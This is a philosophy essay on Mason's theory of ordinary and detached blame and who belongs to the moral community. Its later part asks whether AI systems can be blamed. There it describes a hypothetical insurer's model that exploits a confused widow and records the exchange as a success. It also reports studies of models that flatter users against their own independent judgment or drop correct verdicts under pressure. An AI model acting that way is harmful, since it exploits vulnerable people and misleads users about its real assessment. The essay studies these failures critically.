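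In her 2024 replies, Mason counts an agent as inside the moral community if he could reach a better moral view by trying harder, starting from the moral ideas he already accepts. She counts him as outside, or "not even on the bus", if he could reach that view only through extensive education by other people.

An agent can be inside the moral community even if no earlier lapse caused her ignorance and nobody could persuade her to change her mind. Aunt Bertha, who is otherwise wonderful but a bit homophobic, may have left the room whenever homosexuality came up for twenty years, and her nephew may sensibly have given up. She is inside because her view of the gay couple next door fits badly with her other beliefs and she could notice this, even if laziness or bitterness keeps her from noticing for the rest of her life.

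JoJo may be as clever and as emotionally stable as Bertha. In a note to her 2015 paper, Mason suggests that what is damaged may mainly be his ability to see the world as it is, because he trusts his father's inner circle too much and gives other evidence too little weight. If he thought harder about how to rule, he would still be using his father's ideas and might only become a more consistent tyrant.

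Mason lists Bill, the sexist from a completely isolated community, with JoJo as an extreme case. But Bill wishes women no harm, so he may have decent ideas to start from. The most likely reason for putting him outside the moral community is that nobody he has met and nothing he has read could lead him from those ideas to question his belief that women are too silly for responsibility. If he tried harder, he would only reconsider the same evidence. A man who holds the same belief while working in an office full of competent women is inside the moral community, because he only has to pay attention to his colleagues to find evidence against it.

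These two men would state their belief in the same words, so the content of a belief cannot determine who is an outsider. Mason explicitly denies that sexist, racist and homophobic views differ in how far outside Morality they put someone.

Birth and culture don't determine whether an agent is inside the moral community either. Mason counts most people everywhere as insiders, not only educated professors from English-speaking countries. The moral outliers in her 2015 paper had an ordinary moral education, yet she put them outside. One of them is JoJo's father, Jo, whom she imagines growing up in a fairly liberal society before seizing power in a bloody coup. Jo is less clearly outside under the 2024 test. If he still accepts some of what he learned as a boy about other people's suffering, he could probably condemn his own coup on that basis.

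Affection for someone is some evidence that they are inside the moral community, but it doesn't settle the question. Mason's insiders are people she likes: the aunt, a dear friend who is a hard-core Kantian, and a lovely neighbour who voted for Trump. She points out that we can keep up relationships with people whose moral views differ widely from ours, and she takes this to show that we share a framework with them. But JoJo's mother may love him too, and a man whom nobody can stand may understand morality perfectly well.

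The main difficulty with the test is deciding how far "trying harder" could take someone. Almost everybody accepts something from which a good moral argument could begin. JoJo objects when people hurt him, and philosophers have tried to argue from that to a concern for everyone. If any such argument counts, however long, JoJo is inside the moral community, but if the argument has to be obvious to the person herself, Bertha may be outside it. One rough guide, which Mason does not offer, is to look at whether other people have changed their minds from the same starting points. This at least keeps us from judging how hard a view is to reach by how obvious it seems to us. Many people like Bertha have changed their minds about gay neighbours without anyone re-educating them, whereas in the ancient Near East, as Rosen describes it, nobody changed their mind about slavery.

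Mason treats Huckleberry Finn as a borderline case. According to Björnsson and Bykvist, she grants him some esteem in her book for his concern for Jim but no ordinary praise, because he lacks the necessary grasp of Morality. Her hesitation makes sense. Huck understands friendship and can see what sort of man Jim is. But when he asks himself what he ought to do, he consults the code he learned as a child, which requires him to turn Jim in, so trying harder to do right might have led him to do wrong. If he had turned Jim in, it would be hard to say with confidence that he had failed by his own standards.

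It is risky to draw the boundary of the moral community by appealing to what everyone feels about Huck and JoJo. Philosophers have often assumed that everyone shares their reactions to these two characters. In *Huck vs. Jojo*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2015) tested this on ordinary people and concluded that two common assumptions need qualifying. The first is that growing up without moral knowledge excuses people, and the second is that whatever excuses someone from blame also deprives him of praise.

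Mason leaves other cases open, such as a society in transition from one morality to another. She thinks it is right to have no firm view about them, and that we shouldn't force a complicated situation into a neat theory. For someone who has to decide anyway, the doubt is at least a reason to ask more questions before asking for remorse.

### False morality, indifference and blindness to moral reasons

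In Chapter 7 of her book, Mason considers three sorts of people who might be outsiders. Some are in the grip of a false morality, some grasp Morality but lack the motivation to follow it, and some fail to see that moral considerations give anyone a reason to act. All three can do terrible things calmly, so they are easy to confuse.

JoJo has values and could explain them, but his morality is false. Carlsson reports that, for Mason, moral ignorance this deep is enough to put someone outside the moral community, and only detached blame is then appropriate. Shallower ignorance is not enough. Bertha's view of her neighbours is also false, but she holds better views that she could use to correct it.

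Scrooge, who can recognise his wrongs but never cares about them, is an example of the second sort, and Mason does not exempt him from ordinary blame. More generally, she argues that people who understand Morality but lack the capacity to act otherwise might still be blameworthy. This is her most disputable verdict, since a man whom morality cannot move presumably cannot feel remorse either. It is easier to accept if we remember that we can be entitled to someone's remorse without expecting to get it.

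Robert Harris claimed to know right from wrong, but he is the best candidate for someone who could not see moral considerations as reasons. Mason thinks Rosen's phrase "bare ignorance of the rational force of moral considerations" describes him fairly. Such a person is like a man who knows every rule of a religion he does not follow. The man can say exactly what the religion forbids on the Sabbath, but this gives him no reason to put down his phone. In 2015 Mason concluded that Harris did not grasp what morality required of him, so we could blame him only in the detached way. Her later account of trying supports the same conclusion, because Harris does not seem to accept that the standard applies to him.

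Scrooge and Harris can both state a rule and break it without a qualm, but one way to tell them apart is by how they react to being wronged themselves. If Scrooge complains that a debtor has cheated him, and means more than that he wants his money, he is treating fairness as something that gives people reasons. Bonnie, who took a family's cab because she didn't much care about their right to it, would presumably be outraged if a stranger took hers. Rosen counts her as morally ignorant, but her outrage would suggest that she understands rights well enough and can be asked to apologise. The evidence is not conclusive, because people can be furious about a loss and use moral words only to express their anger.

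### A gap exactly where the wrong is

Johnson King, one of the three critics Mason answers in the 2024 replies, argues that the threshold fits poorly with the idea of failing by one's own lights. Aunt Bertha can serve as an example.

1. Ordinary blame fits wrongdoers who have a sufficient grasp of Morality.
2. A sufficient grasp need not be complete, so someone can have one and still misunderstand an important part of morality.
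3. Bertha understands morality well overall and misunderstands it exactly where she treats her neighbours badly. So ordinary blame should fit her for this.
4. But ordinary blame reminds a wrongdoer of something she already knows, and it requires that she failed by her own lights.
5. Bertha's moral beliefs do not cover the point she is missing, since that is what it means to have a gap. She did not fail by her own lights, and so ordinary blame does not fit her.

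It doesn't help to reply that Bertha grasps Morality and so must know deep down that she is doing wrong, because that amounts to denying that she has a gap.

Mason replies that it is enough that Bertha should have known, even if she did not. Mason adds that the sort of case Johnson King concentrates on is extremely unlikely. The idea of a reminder then survives in a weaker form. We can remind Bertha that she believes in being kind to people and ask why the couple next door are an exception, though we cannot remind her that she is wronging them.

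This works for Bertha, and probably for most prejudice, which tends to last because people avoid examining it. It works less well when a mistake follows from someone's principles. Suppose a hard-core Kantian like Mason's friend believes that only rational beings matter in themselves, and is careless with a dog. If the capacity to suffer is what really matters, he has a large gap in his moral understanding. But trying harder will not close it, because his view of animals fits his other beliefs and he can defend it rather well. It would be absurd to call him a stranger to morality. People like him are not vanishingly rare, since thoughtful people often follow a principle in good faith to a wrong conclusion.

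It seems better to apply the test to each wrong separately than to the person overall. Mason might insist that ordinary blame fits the Kantian for wronging the dog because he passes the threshold overall. But he could not have known better by trying, and she says that being able to do so is crucial to ordinary blame. If we judge each wrong separately, he would face ordinary blame for breaking a promise and at most detached blame for wronging the dog, which agrees with Mason's remark that blame is patchy. Bill would also be easier to place, since his moral understanding may be sound about everything except women. But "inside" and "outside" would then describe a person's relation to a particular wrong, and we could call someone an outsider without qualification only if, like JoJo, he had misunderstood nearly everything about morality.

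Markovits does not face the puzzle, because she thinks we can blame Bertha for caring too little about the couple, whatever Bertha knows.

### Blaming people in order to teach them

In *Ordinary and Detached Blameworthiness* (2021), Jan Willem Wieland questions the boundary by asking what ordinary blame is for. He agrees that if its function is to remind wrongdoers of values they already share, we shouldn't direct it at people who don't know their conduct is problematic. But if we blame people to pass on values they don't yet have, he thinks the account would have to change a little.

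A young chef who has worked only in kitchens where everyone humiliates the juniors might do the same in a new job and make a colleague furious. Her anger may be the first sign he has had that this is cruelty and not training. She can't be reminding him of something he already knew, but she hasn't given up on him either, since she expects him to understand her.

Flanders reports that Mason's book discusses something close to this, which she calls blaming people "proleptically". It means blaming someone who is not yet a member of the moral community in order to draw him into it. Flanders places this between ordinary and detached blame. He also points out that our attitude towards children may move slowly from detached to ordinary blame as they grow up, even for the same kind of behaviour. Strawson had exempted children from the reactive attitudes, but Mason, in her 2015 paper, thinks that we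 can and do take those attitudes towards them in a modified form.

Wieland's suggestion would bring more agents into the moral community, though perhaps not many more. If blame is meant to communicate new values, its target has to be able to learn them from being blamed. The chef might learn them in an afternoon, but JoJo needs an extensive education, which a peasant's indignation will not provide.

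Blame can be useful as teaching without being deserved, since shouting at an innocent apprentice might make him more careful too. What the colleague may demand of the chef also depends on whether he could have seen for himself what he was doing to the juniors. If he could, he owes them remorse for last week. If he could not, she can reasonably expect him to stop and to take in what she says. He may well feel remorse once he has, but it is doubtful that he owed it to anyone beforehand.

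### The people whom such boundaries have excluded

Communities have often been wrong about who can take part in moral life. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025), a conference talk, criticises the assumption that moral responsibility belongs only, or at least typically, to neurotypical adult humans, whose minds work in the ways their society treats as standard. Its target is Strawson, who exempted young children and people with compulsions, "insanity" or milder psychological disorders. The talk draws on Shelley Tremain, who argues that Strawson marks out the moral domain by excluding disabled people, and on August Gorman, who objects to the pity in his view. It also argues that prejudice and policy, not nature, push disabled people out of shared life, and it criticises philosophers for speculating about how much agency disabled people have instead of asking them.

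Mason instead asks whether someone has a grasp of Morality, and she thinks that most people in the world have a sufficient one. Neither a diagnosis nor being twelve years old shows that someone lacks it. Someone with a compulsion, for example, may understand exactly what is wrong with what he keeps doing. The talk goes further and cites Indigenous philosophers who include salmon and rivers in relationships of responsibility. Mason cannot agree with them, at least about ordinary blame, because a river cannot try to do anything.

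Even so, Mason's account could exclude people unfairly in practice. Nobody can observe a grasp of Morality directly, so people infer it from how someone talks and whether he looks sorry. An autistic man who apologises in a flat voice, without making eye contact, may be as remorseful as anyone else. In *Moral Appraisal for Everyone*, Field (2021) argues that a related problem arises with some neuroatypical people for theories on which it matters whether a person responds directly to what makes an act right or wrong, such as somebody's pain. Field proposes asking instead whether someone responds to the reasons it is reasonable to expect her to respond to, whatever their content. Suppose a woman seldom notices when people are upset, and so follows explicit rules about what not to say to them. Someone looking for spontaneous sympathy might think poorly of her, but Mason need not, since following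 the rules is this woman's way of trying to do well by Morality.

The talk also reports an argument by Jules Holroyd that is more troublesome for Mason. Some of Strawson's followers hold that a community's practices determine what responsibility is, much as the fashion world determines what is fashionable. Holroyd objects that on this view we cannot recognise when the practices themselves are oppressive. Mason says that she assumes our Morality is roughly correct, that her argument does not depend on this, and that she has chosen "the broad one that happens to be ours". But if our broad outlook is badly wrong about some group of people, those who reject the mistake may look as if they fail to grasp Morality. Her test protects them to some extent, because no single belief puts anyone outside and because reformers usually argue from values their opponents share, though a judge has to listen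 to the argument to find that out.

Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of a book by the philosopher Ciurria, reports her claim that people tend to see members of marginalised groups as less rational and yet treat them as more blameworthy. This is puzzling on Strawson's theory, where blaming someone goes with taking him seriously as a person. Detached blame makes it much less puzzling, because such blame can be fierce and expects no answer. If we wrongly put someone outside the moral community, we still condemn him, and we also stop listening to his defence.

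### Strangers and monsters

A judge can mistakenly treat a stranger as a monster. This often begins with one shocking opinion or an unfamiliar manner, after which the judge stops talking to the stranger and only talks about him. The stranger may say that he had no choice, that other people did worse, or that the accusation is unfair. These may be terrible excuses, but someone who offers them usually accepts that there is something to excuse. A judge who has already decided that the stranger is a monster will hear only symptoms or manipulation, so nothing the stranger says could count in his favour.

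This is probably the more common mistake, because real outsiders are rare. Mason said in 2024 that the extreme cases are usually fictional characters. In 2015 she had offered Muammar Gaddafi, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il as real versions of JoJo, but only Kim inherited his position from his father. The other two helped seize power, which makes them look more like Jo.

The opposite mistake is to treat a monster as a careless neighbour. A judge who makes it assumes that JoJo must know, somewhere, that torturing peasants is wrong, and keeps asking him to admit it while the peasants remain in danger. The judge mistakes JoJo's refusals for stubbornness and his politeness for progress. But JoJo is more puzzled than defensive, which is a sign that the judge has misread him. It has never occurred to JoJo that he might owe the peasants a justification, so he doesn't invent one. If he does apologise,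 he apologises to whoever has power over him, asks what will happen to him, and goes back to the dungeon when that person leaves. Fluent moral talk, from a person or an AI system, proves little if it doesn't change how the speaker acts in the next case.

A single conversation may not reveal which mistake we are making. A frightened man may say nothing, and Solomon, the professor who ignores his female colleagues, would deny everything while knowing he was in the wrong. It still helps to start by addressing the person as someone who can answer, because we can learn even from a bad answer. If Bertha storms out because we called her unkind, she evidently minds being unkind.

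## Whether an AI system can be a target of ordinary blame

Imagine that an insurance company uses a language model to answer its customers. The model persuades a confused widow to keep paying for a policy she can never claim on. Its working notes record that she is confused and that the policy is useless to her, but they list the exchange as a success. The model had the facts right but failed to recognize that what it did was wrong. Before we tell it that it should have known better, we need to know whether it has a sufficient grasp of Morality, whether it can take in what we say and act on it, and whether blame requires it to be capable of remorse.

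In Mason's text, belonging to the moral community requires only grasping the moral standard and accepting that it applies to oneself. A blamer may then ask for acknowledgement and remorse. Other philosophers have added that the target of blame must be able to correct itself as circumstances change, or that it must be conscious. These additions matter a great deal for AI systems, because a system might meet Mason's conditions but fail the others.

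### Grasping morality without a childhood

A language model had no childhood, but developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, in which people accuse each other, apologise, make excuses and argue about what they owe their families. This training contains far more moral argument than Bill or JoJo ever heard. Bill, the sexist from the isolated community, never came across anything that could have changed his mind, and JoJo trusted only his father's inner circle. So the lack of a shared upbringing does not exclude a model from the moral community. Training on human writing does not necessarily make it a member either, because the same writing could also teach a system to produce moral talk without understanding it.

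Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a paper in *Nature* in 2026 on how to tell the difference. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that they distinguish moral performance, producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three obstacles they identify to telling the two apart. A model may be reproducing patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case, which they call the facsimile problem. Judging well also requires weighing many considerations at once and ignoring irrelevant ones. And models can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without having a stable one of their own. This last obstacle is awkward for Mason, because if a system argues like a Kantian in one conversation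 and like a utilitarian in the next, it is hard to say which of its own standards it failed to meet. An article from UAB, co-author May's university, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision for which plausible-sounding advice would not be enough.

*MoReBench* (2025) tests models' reasoning as well as their conclusions. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. For half of those dilemmas, another model checked which criteria each system's reasoning met. On average, the 14 models' reasoning met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since a system can avoid giving harmful advice by giving very little advice.

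Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers were listing everything a good answer might mention, while the models were answering a question, and nobody puts every relevant consideration into an answer. They therefore asked models to write lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. The lists from three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the philosophers had included, which is good evidence that the models know what is morally relevant. But being able to list the considerations is only weak evidence of being able to use them. Four much smaller models covered 81.2% to 86.2%, even though their ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 53.5% to 58.4%, against 68.2% to 71.9% for the leading models.

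Someone trying to live by Morality also has to notice what matters when nobody has pointed it out. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with ordinary people. On 12 dilemmas from earlier research, 590 judges rated the models' answers as good as the human ones or better on every question. The researchers then prepared 12 new stories, removed the morally loaded words and surrounded the important facts with irrelevant ones. This time the judges rated three of the six models worse than people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the weakest result, which implies that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The gap is modest, the human answers were the best of several for each story, and newer models have since replaced all six. But the widow's case resembles the new stories more than the old dilemmas, because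 her letters are not labelled as being about exploitation.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether language models weigh moral considerations consistently. They gave five models pairs of wrongs and asked which was worse. If a model treats cruelty as worse than disloyalty and disloyalty as worse than desecrating a shrine, it should also treat cruelty as worse than desecration. Each model faced 12 sets of such choices. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking, with the model judging the higher-ranked wrong to be worse at least half the time in every pair. Only 8 sets met a threshold of nine times in ten. Reversing the order of the options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, Grok moved violations of physical care from the worst kind of wrong to nearly the least bad.

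The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the order of the options affects people too. GPT-5.2 did much better than the others. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five appeared to have a stable ranking much like that of most people, but for three of those four, that ranking matched none of the individual sets of answers. We should therefore be careful about inferring from a good average that a model has values it could fail to live up to.

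But Mason's threshold is not very demanding. She counts most people as insiders, and many of them would do badly on these tests. The leading models probably know enough about ordinary wrongs, such as taking advantage of a confused person, for their mistakes to be unlike JoJo's. They may still be unable to apply this knowledge in a particular case. We also need to find out whether the system could have corrected the mistake by itself, as Mason's 2024 test requires.

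### Whether it could have got there by trying harder

We can only guess what Aunt Bertha would think if she tried harder. But we can give an AI system the same case many times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, so we can turn Mason's test into a procedure.

1. Collect cases in which the system had the facts right and the broad moral outlook that people share gives a clear verdict. Include things that the system itself did, since it might judge other people well and never apply the standard to itself.
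2. Choose 100 cases in which the system's verdict was wrong and 100 in which it was right. In each hundred, half of its verdicts should condemn the act and half should permit it.
3. Ask the system to reconsider all 200 in the same words. Do not mention a new fact, a missing consideration or anyone else's opinion.
4. Run the cases again with an irrelevant remark in place of the request, to see how often the verdicts change anyway.

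Suppose that two systems produce the following results. The numbers are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts revised, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Right verdicts revised, out of 100 | 5 | 70 |
| Share of all revisions that were corrections | 94% | 53% |
| Right verdicts afterwards, out of 200 | 175 | 110 |

System B gives up its right verdicts almost as readily as it corrects its mistakes. A tester who challenged only the mistakes would miss this, because each system corrected 80 of them. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable statistical test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. If System B's revisions were equally likely to be improvements or mistakes, a split at least as uneven as 80 to 70 would occur nearly half the time, so its corrections aren't evidence that it can work out better answers. System A can apparently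 reach a better view from what it already has, so for wrongs of the kind tested it belongs in the same category as Bertha.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, ran a similar test on nine models. They told each model that experts, or most people, favoured the answer it had not given. On factual questions, the models gave up 40.2% of their wrong answers and 31.8% of their right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. GPT-4o-mini revised more than 60% of its moral answers whether they were right or wrong, much like System B. GPT-4o revised about 15% of its wrong moral answers and 13% of its right ones, so it changed its answers far less often but was not much better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Asking the models for some reasoning first made them revise both wrong and right answers more often.

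These results are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that models can correct their own moral mistakes. The models' first answers to the moral questions were right 50.3% of the time on average, and each question had only two options. If a model matches the benchmark no more often than chance would, its "right" and "wrong" answers differ mainly by luck, and we should expect it to revise both equally often. An appeal to experts is also a kind of evidence, and a sensible person might change her mind because of it. A fairer test would use questions on which the system clearly does better than chance, and would leave out the appeal to experts.

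*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) shows why the procedure needs the irrelevant remark. The study wrote a verdict into a conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user either disagree or merely mention having looked at the question again. At the end of the first stage of its pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, the open model OLMo-3 7B abandoned such verdicts 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone. Huang and Cai also found that models built from the same base abandon their verdicts on different questions, depending on their later training. When the user disagreed, the chance that the model Hermes-3 would abandon its verdict on someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy rose from 12% to 94%. So we have to run the procedure on the particular system we want to blame, using cases that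 resemble the wrong it did.

AI systems will unavoidably revise some right verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about 7% of verdicts changed when a trivial detail was added to a story, such as that the people were having breakfast, and more than 20% changed when the story was told from a different perspective. System A's 5 out of 100 would be impressively low.

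A model that yields is not necessarily flattering the user, either. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found no model that yielded more to content presented as the user's than to content presented as the model's own. Perhaps these systems tend to go along with whatever is already in the conversation. Going along would not be trying harder in Mason's sense, since trying means looking for the better answer rather than just accepting the latest one.

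A sceptic could say that even System A isn't reconsidering anything. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that prompting a model to improve its moral answers shifts its internal activity in particular directions, and that adding the same shift artificially could change its behaviour even more than the prompt did. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such self-correction as effective but superficial. On this view, the request to reconsider pushes the system towards more moral answers without improving its understanding.

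I don't think the mechanism settles the matter, because something presumably also changes in Bertha's brain when she thinks again. It matters more whether the change depends on the case. A change that made a system more disapproving in every case would correct the verdicts that were too lenient, but it would also spoil many lenient verdicts that were right. The procedure therefore needs both right and wrong examples of lenient and disapproving verdicts.

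Sometimes an AI system has already produced the better verdict. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models judged people's conduct independently with what they told the people themselves. The models sometimes judged independently that a user was at fault but told the user the opposite. The reverse change was significantly rarer. A human adviser who did this would know better, and we could blame her in the ordinary way. In an AI system, this behavior is good evidence that a better answer was available, but it is not conclusive, because the system may have no settled view and simply give different verdicts to different audiences.

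Passing the procedure is stronger evidence than failing it. Bertha could resist every request to reconsider for twenty years and still be someone who should have known better, and a system might fail because of how we phrased the request. If it fails, we can give it more time, or mention the consideration it missed and see whether it applies it to the next case. If nothing short of retraining on thousands of examples works, the system is more like JoJo, who needs an extensive education.

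### Acknowledging a wrong and carrying it forward

Suppose the insurer's model passes. When we confront it about the widow, it writes that it took advantage of her and is deeply sorry. Language models produce sentences like this easily, so we need to know whether this one is connected to what the model did or will do next.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, describes two relevant cases. Studies found that dogs have the same guilty look when they have done nothing wrong and merely expect a scolding, though owners often think a dog looks guilty because it knows it has misbehaved. Some image generators, when asked for a room with no elephant, used to produce a room with an elephant. If the user complained, the generators apologised and produced another image with an elephant.

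One test, based on the dogs, is to accuse the system of things it did not do as often as of things it did. If it apologises equally often for both, its apologies, like the dog's look, do not depend on whether it did what it is accused of. Another test, based on the image generators, is to wait until the system has admitted that it exploited the widow, then give it a customer who is vulnerable in a different way, perhaps a man who has just lost his job, without mentioning the earlier case. If the admission makes no difference to how it treats him, it is hard to take seriously. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that the models of its time could not use outside feedback effectively when correcting their moral answers, but later models need to be tested separately.

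Fleig-Goldstein bases his account of AI accountability on this kind of evidence. He holds that a system is accountable if it has a strong enough commitment to the relevant norms. Commitment is more than a habit of following a norm, because people can be committed to a norm and still break it. Somebody who is committed will criticise herself or accept criticism when she fails, and try to do better. He argues that we can recognise commitment without looking inside the system, by changing what helps or hinders it, such as giving it less time, more memory or misleading information. If the system still does the best it can, and changes its methods where it needs to, it has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity, which he considers necessary and sufficient for commitment.

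Commitments come in degrees on this account. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and there is nothing else on the menu, a second gives in only when he is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Each has a commitment, and we learn its strength by finding when it breaks down. GPT-3 would agree that three plus three is seven if the user insisted, whereas GPT-4 kept answering six. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as a sign that GPT-4 has a real though limited commitment to norms of reasoning. We could test the insurer's model in a similar way by offering it a bonus for every policy it renews and seeing whether it still leaves confused customers alone.

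An obvious objection is that this makes commitment too easy to attribute. A navigation app keeps finding new routes to the airport around floods and closed bridges, but nobody thinks it should be ashamed when we miss the flight. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system can be committed to any end, including winning at chess, but he says we can hold it accountable only if it is committed to the norms of the relevant domain. He also compares his test to a memory test, which can show that someone has a good memory without showing how her brain stores memories. If accountability requires beliefs or intentions, he thinks a system with the capacity he describes will have them.

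This reply is reasonable, because robust pursuit of a goal is much better evidence than a fluent apology. But the tester chooses the goal, and the system may pursue it only because somebody set it as a target. Mason requires the wrongdoer to accept that the standard applies to her, so that she fails by her own standards. To show this, the system would have to treat its lapses as reasons to criticise itself and not just as obstacles to a better score. The tests with the false accusations and the man who lost his job would give us some evidence of whether it does.

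Limited memory makes uptake harder. In the simplest deployments, a model keeps what we tell it only until the conversation ends, and in a long conversation it may lose track of what came in the middle. Some systems save notes that they can read later, but more lasting changes usually require the developer to retrain the model. Fleig-Goldstein sets retraining aside and asks what a deployed model can learn within its context, much as we would judge an adult by how she responds now.

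He also suggests that we should excuse failures that an agent cannot reasonably be expected to remedy, such as ordinary forgetting, but stop treating the agent as competent if it cannot improve enough after being corrected. A model that forgets every rebuke overnight seems to fit both descriptions. It did not choose its limited memory and cannot enlarge it, and this limit also prevents it from improving from one day to the next.

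Ordinary blame doesn't always require later improvement. A dying man can sincerely admit that he cheated his sister, although he has no time left to treat her better. He would have treated her better if he had lived. Similarly, a system might take in the blame if it would treat the next customer differently for as long as it retained the conversation. Mason's account doesn't seem to require more than this, since the blamer asks for acknowledgement and remorse, not a guarantee of better conduct.

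Copies raise a different problem, because one model may conduct thousands of conversations at once, and an apology in one changes nothing in the others. If each conversation is a separate agent, the agent that cheated the widow is gone by the time we complain, and the one that answers us knows about it only from the record. It might recognise that it would have done the same, and it could promise to act differently, but it would not owe remorse, just as a man who shares his twin brother's temper does not owe remorse for his brother's punch. If the agent is instead the model that all the conversations share, it did cheat the widow, but an apology in one conversation is not an apology from the model as a whole. The clearest target for ordinary blame would be a system that we confront within the same conversation, or one with a continuing memory of its own conduct.

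### Whether remorse has to be felt

Carlsson objected that Mason's demand for remorse is a demand for something painful, and he worried about people who do not deserve that pain. An AI system may be unable to feel pain at all, and we have no reliable way to check. If remorse is necessarily painful and the system cannot feel pain, then blaming it in the ordinary way means demanding remorse that it cannot feel.

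In *Moral Zombies* (2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient. She thinks they are something like moral zombies, which behave exactly like moral people but have no experiences. On her view, one has to know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to hurt someone. A system that feels nothing may assign numbers to a list of "values", but it doesn't value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons. If she is right, an unfeeling system has no real grasp of Morality, however well it does in the reconsideration procedure.

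The claim about pain is open to doubt. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can understand that it is wrong to break someone's arm. Véliz could answer that they have been lonely or frightened, and can infer from those experiences why it is wrong to cause physical pain. But many wrongs do not depend on pain. Reading a friend's diary is wrong even if he never finds out, and an AI system could understand what privacy and trust are for without having felt betrayed. It might understand less than we do, but Mason requires only enough understanding to be able to try to live by Morality.

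Véliz's claim about valuing is harder to answer. Mason puts Robert Harris outside the moral community because he could state moral rules but apparently did not see them as reasons. An unfeeling system might be in the same position. With people, we can look at how they react when someone wrongs them, but this evidence may be unavailable for a system with no interests to damage. We can still see whether moral considerations change what the system does when they conflict with its other goals, including in unfamiliar cases. If they do, they at least play the part that reasons play in our own conduct. Véliz would say this isn't enough. Mason's text requires understanding and acceptance of the standard, but does not by itself require that these be felt.

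Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that the law can only hold an official to account if he responds to penalties, and that people do so partly because they can suffer. We mind going to prison because our lives are short and we would rather spend them elsewhere. This is a good reason not to let an AI system replace an official whom we could dismiss or prosecute. But the argument concerns sanctions, and Mason's ordinary blame doesn't depend on those, since an immortal who didn't mind prison could still be wrong by his own standards and admit it.

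We might instead define remorse by what it does, so that it need not be felt. On this definition, remorse begins when someone recognises that she has done wrong, keeps her attention on the person she hurt, makes her willing to give something up to repair the damage, and makes her less likely to do it again. A state that played this role in an AI system would be an artificial reactive attitude, to borrow a phrase from the title of a paper by Dong An. Unlike a polite apology, it would change what the system did even when this interfered with its other goals. For example, the insurer's model might arrange a refund for the widow even though this lowered its sales figures.

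The best reply is that this leaves out what the widow wants. If her son had cheated her and then paid her back promptly and politely, but without any feeling, she would probably think he was not sorry. She might reasonably want less from an insurance company's software. But then she wants something different from what people want from each other in ordinary blame, and it seems clearer to call that acknowledgement and repair than remorse.

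How much this matters depends on whether Mason's blamer demands remorse or, as her book sometimes has it, only hopes for it. If the blamer only hopes for remorse, an unfeeling system that grasps Morality and can acknowledge its wrongs would be a proper target. Mason's verdict about Scrooge also suggests this, since she does not exempt him even though morality never moves him. If the blamer demands remorse, the answer is less clear. Mason thinks that we can be entitled to remorse we do not expect to get. But she also limits our obligations to what we can attempt with the control we have, and it would be odd to combine this limit with a demand for a feeling the target could never have. I think the demand for remorse should lapse for a system that cannot feel, but the demand for acknowledgement can remain.

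### Demanding an answer

Some philosophers would reject even that demand. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, points out that anger at a car for breaking down is plainly unfitting, and asks whether the same is true of anger at AI systems that behave more like agents. He concludes that the objective attitude is appropriate towards these systems, whether we are asking if a system can answer for what it did, if the act reflects on it, or if we can hold it to account.

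This is a sensible default for most software, including much conversational software. But an exemption must be based on something the target lacks, and each of these senses of responsibility requires something different. A system that could correct its own moral mistakes and change its conduct after criticism would differ from the car in ways that matter to answerability, even if it felt nothing. Tollon could say that these abilities only imitate the ones that make people answerable. He would then need to explain what is missing, and if he says it is feeling, his case depends on an argument like Véliz's.

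In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues for demanding answers from machines. He worries that technology whose behaviour we cannot understand cuts us off from the world. He proposes designing some systems to recognise when people are demanding an answer and to respond accordingly. This requires neither remorse nor consciousness, but it preserves part of the conversation that Mason describes, because a person who asks "Why did you do that to her?" is treating the system as something that can give its reasons.

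However, the system's answer may have little to do with why it acted. A model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, including the opposite of what it did. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on AI moral reasoning, cites Snoswell and colleagues' finding that even studies of models' justifications do not test whether the reasoning supports the final decision. People also invent reasons after the fact, but we usually know them well enough to notice when an excuse is out of character.

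Tigard's proposal therefore requires checking the system's answers. If the insurer's model says that it kept the widow paying because it thought she wanted the cover, we can rerun the exchange with a customer who clearly says that she does not. If the model sells to her anyway, its explanation was only an excuse. If it stops, we have some reason to believe the explanation, and we can go on to ask whether it should have noticed that the widow was confused. If a system's answers pass such checks, it makes sense to ask it to admit the wrong and to treat the next customer differently, whether or not it can be sorry.

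## Whether an AI system has a will that detached blame can fit

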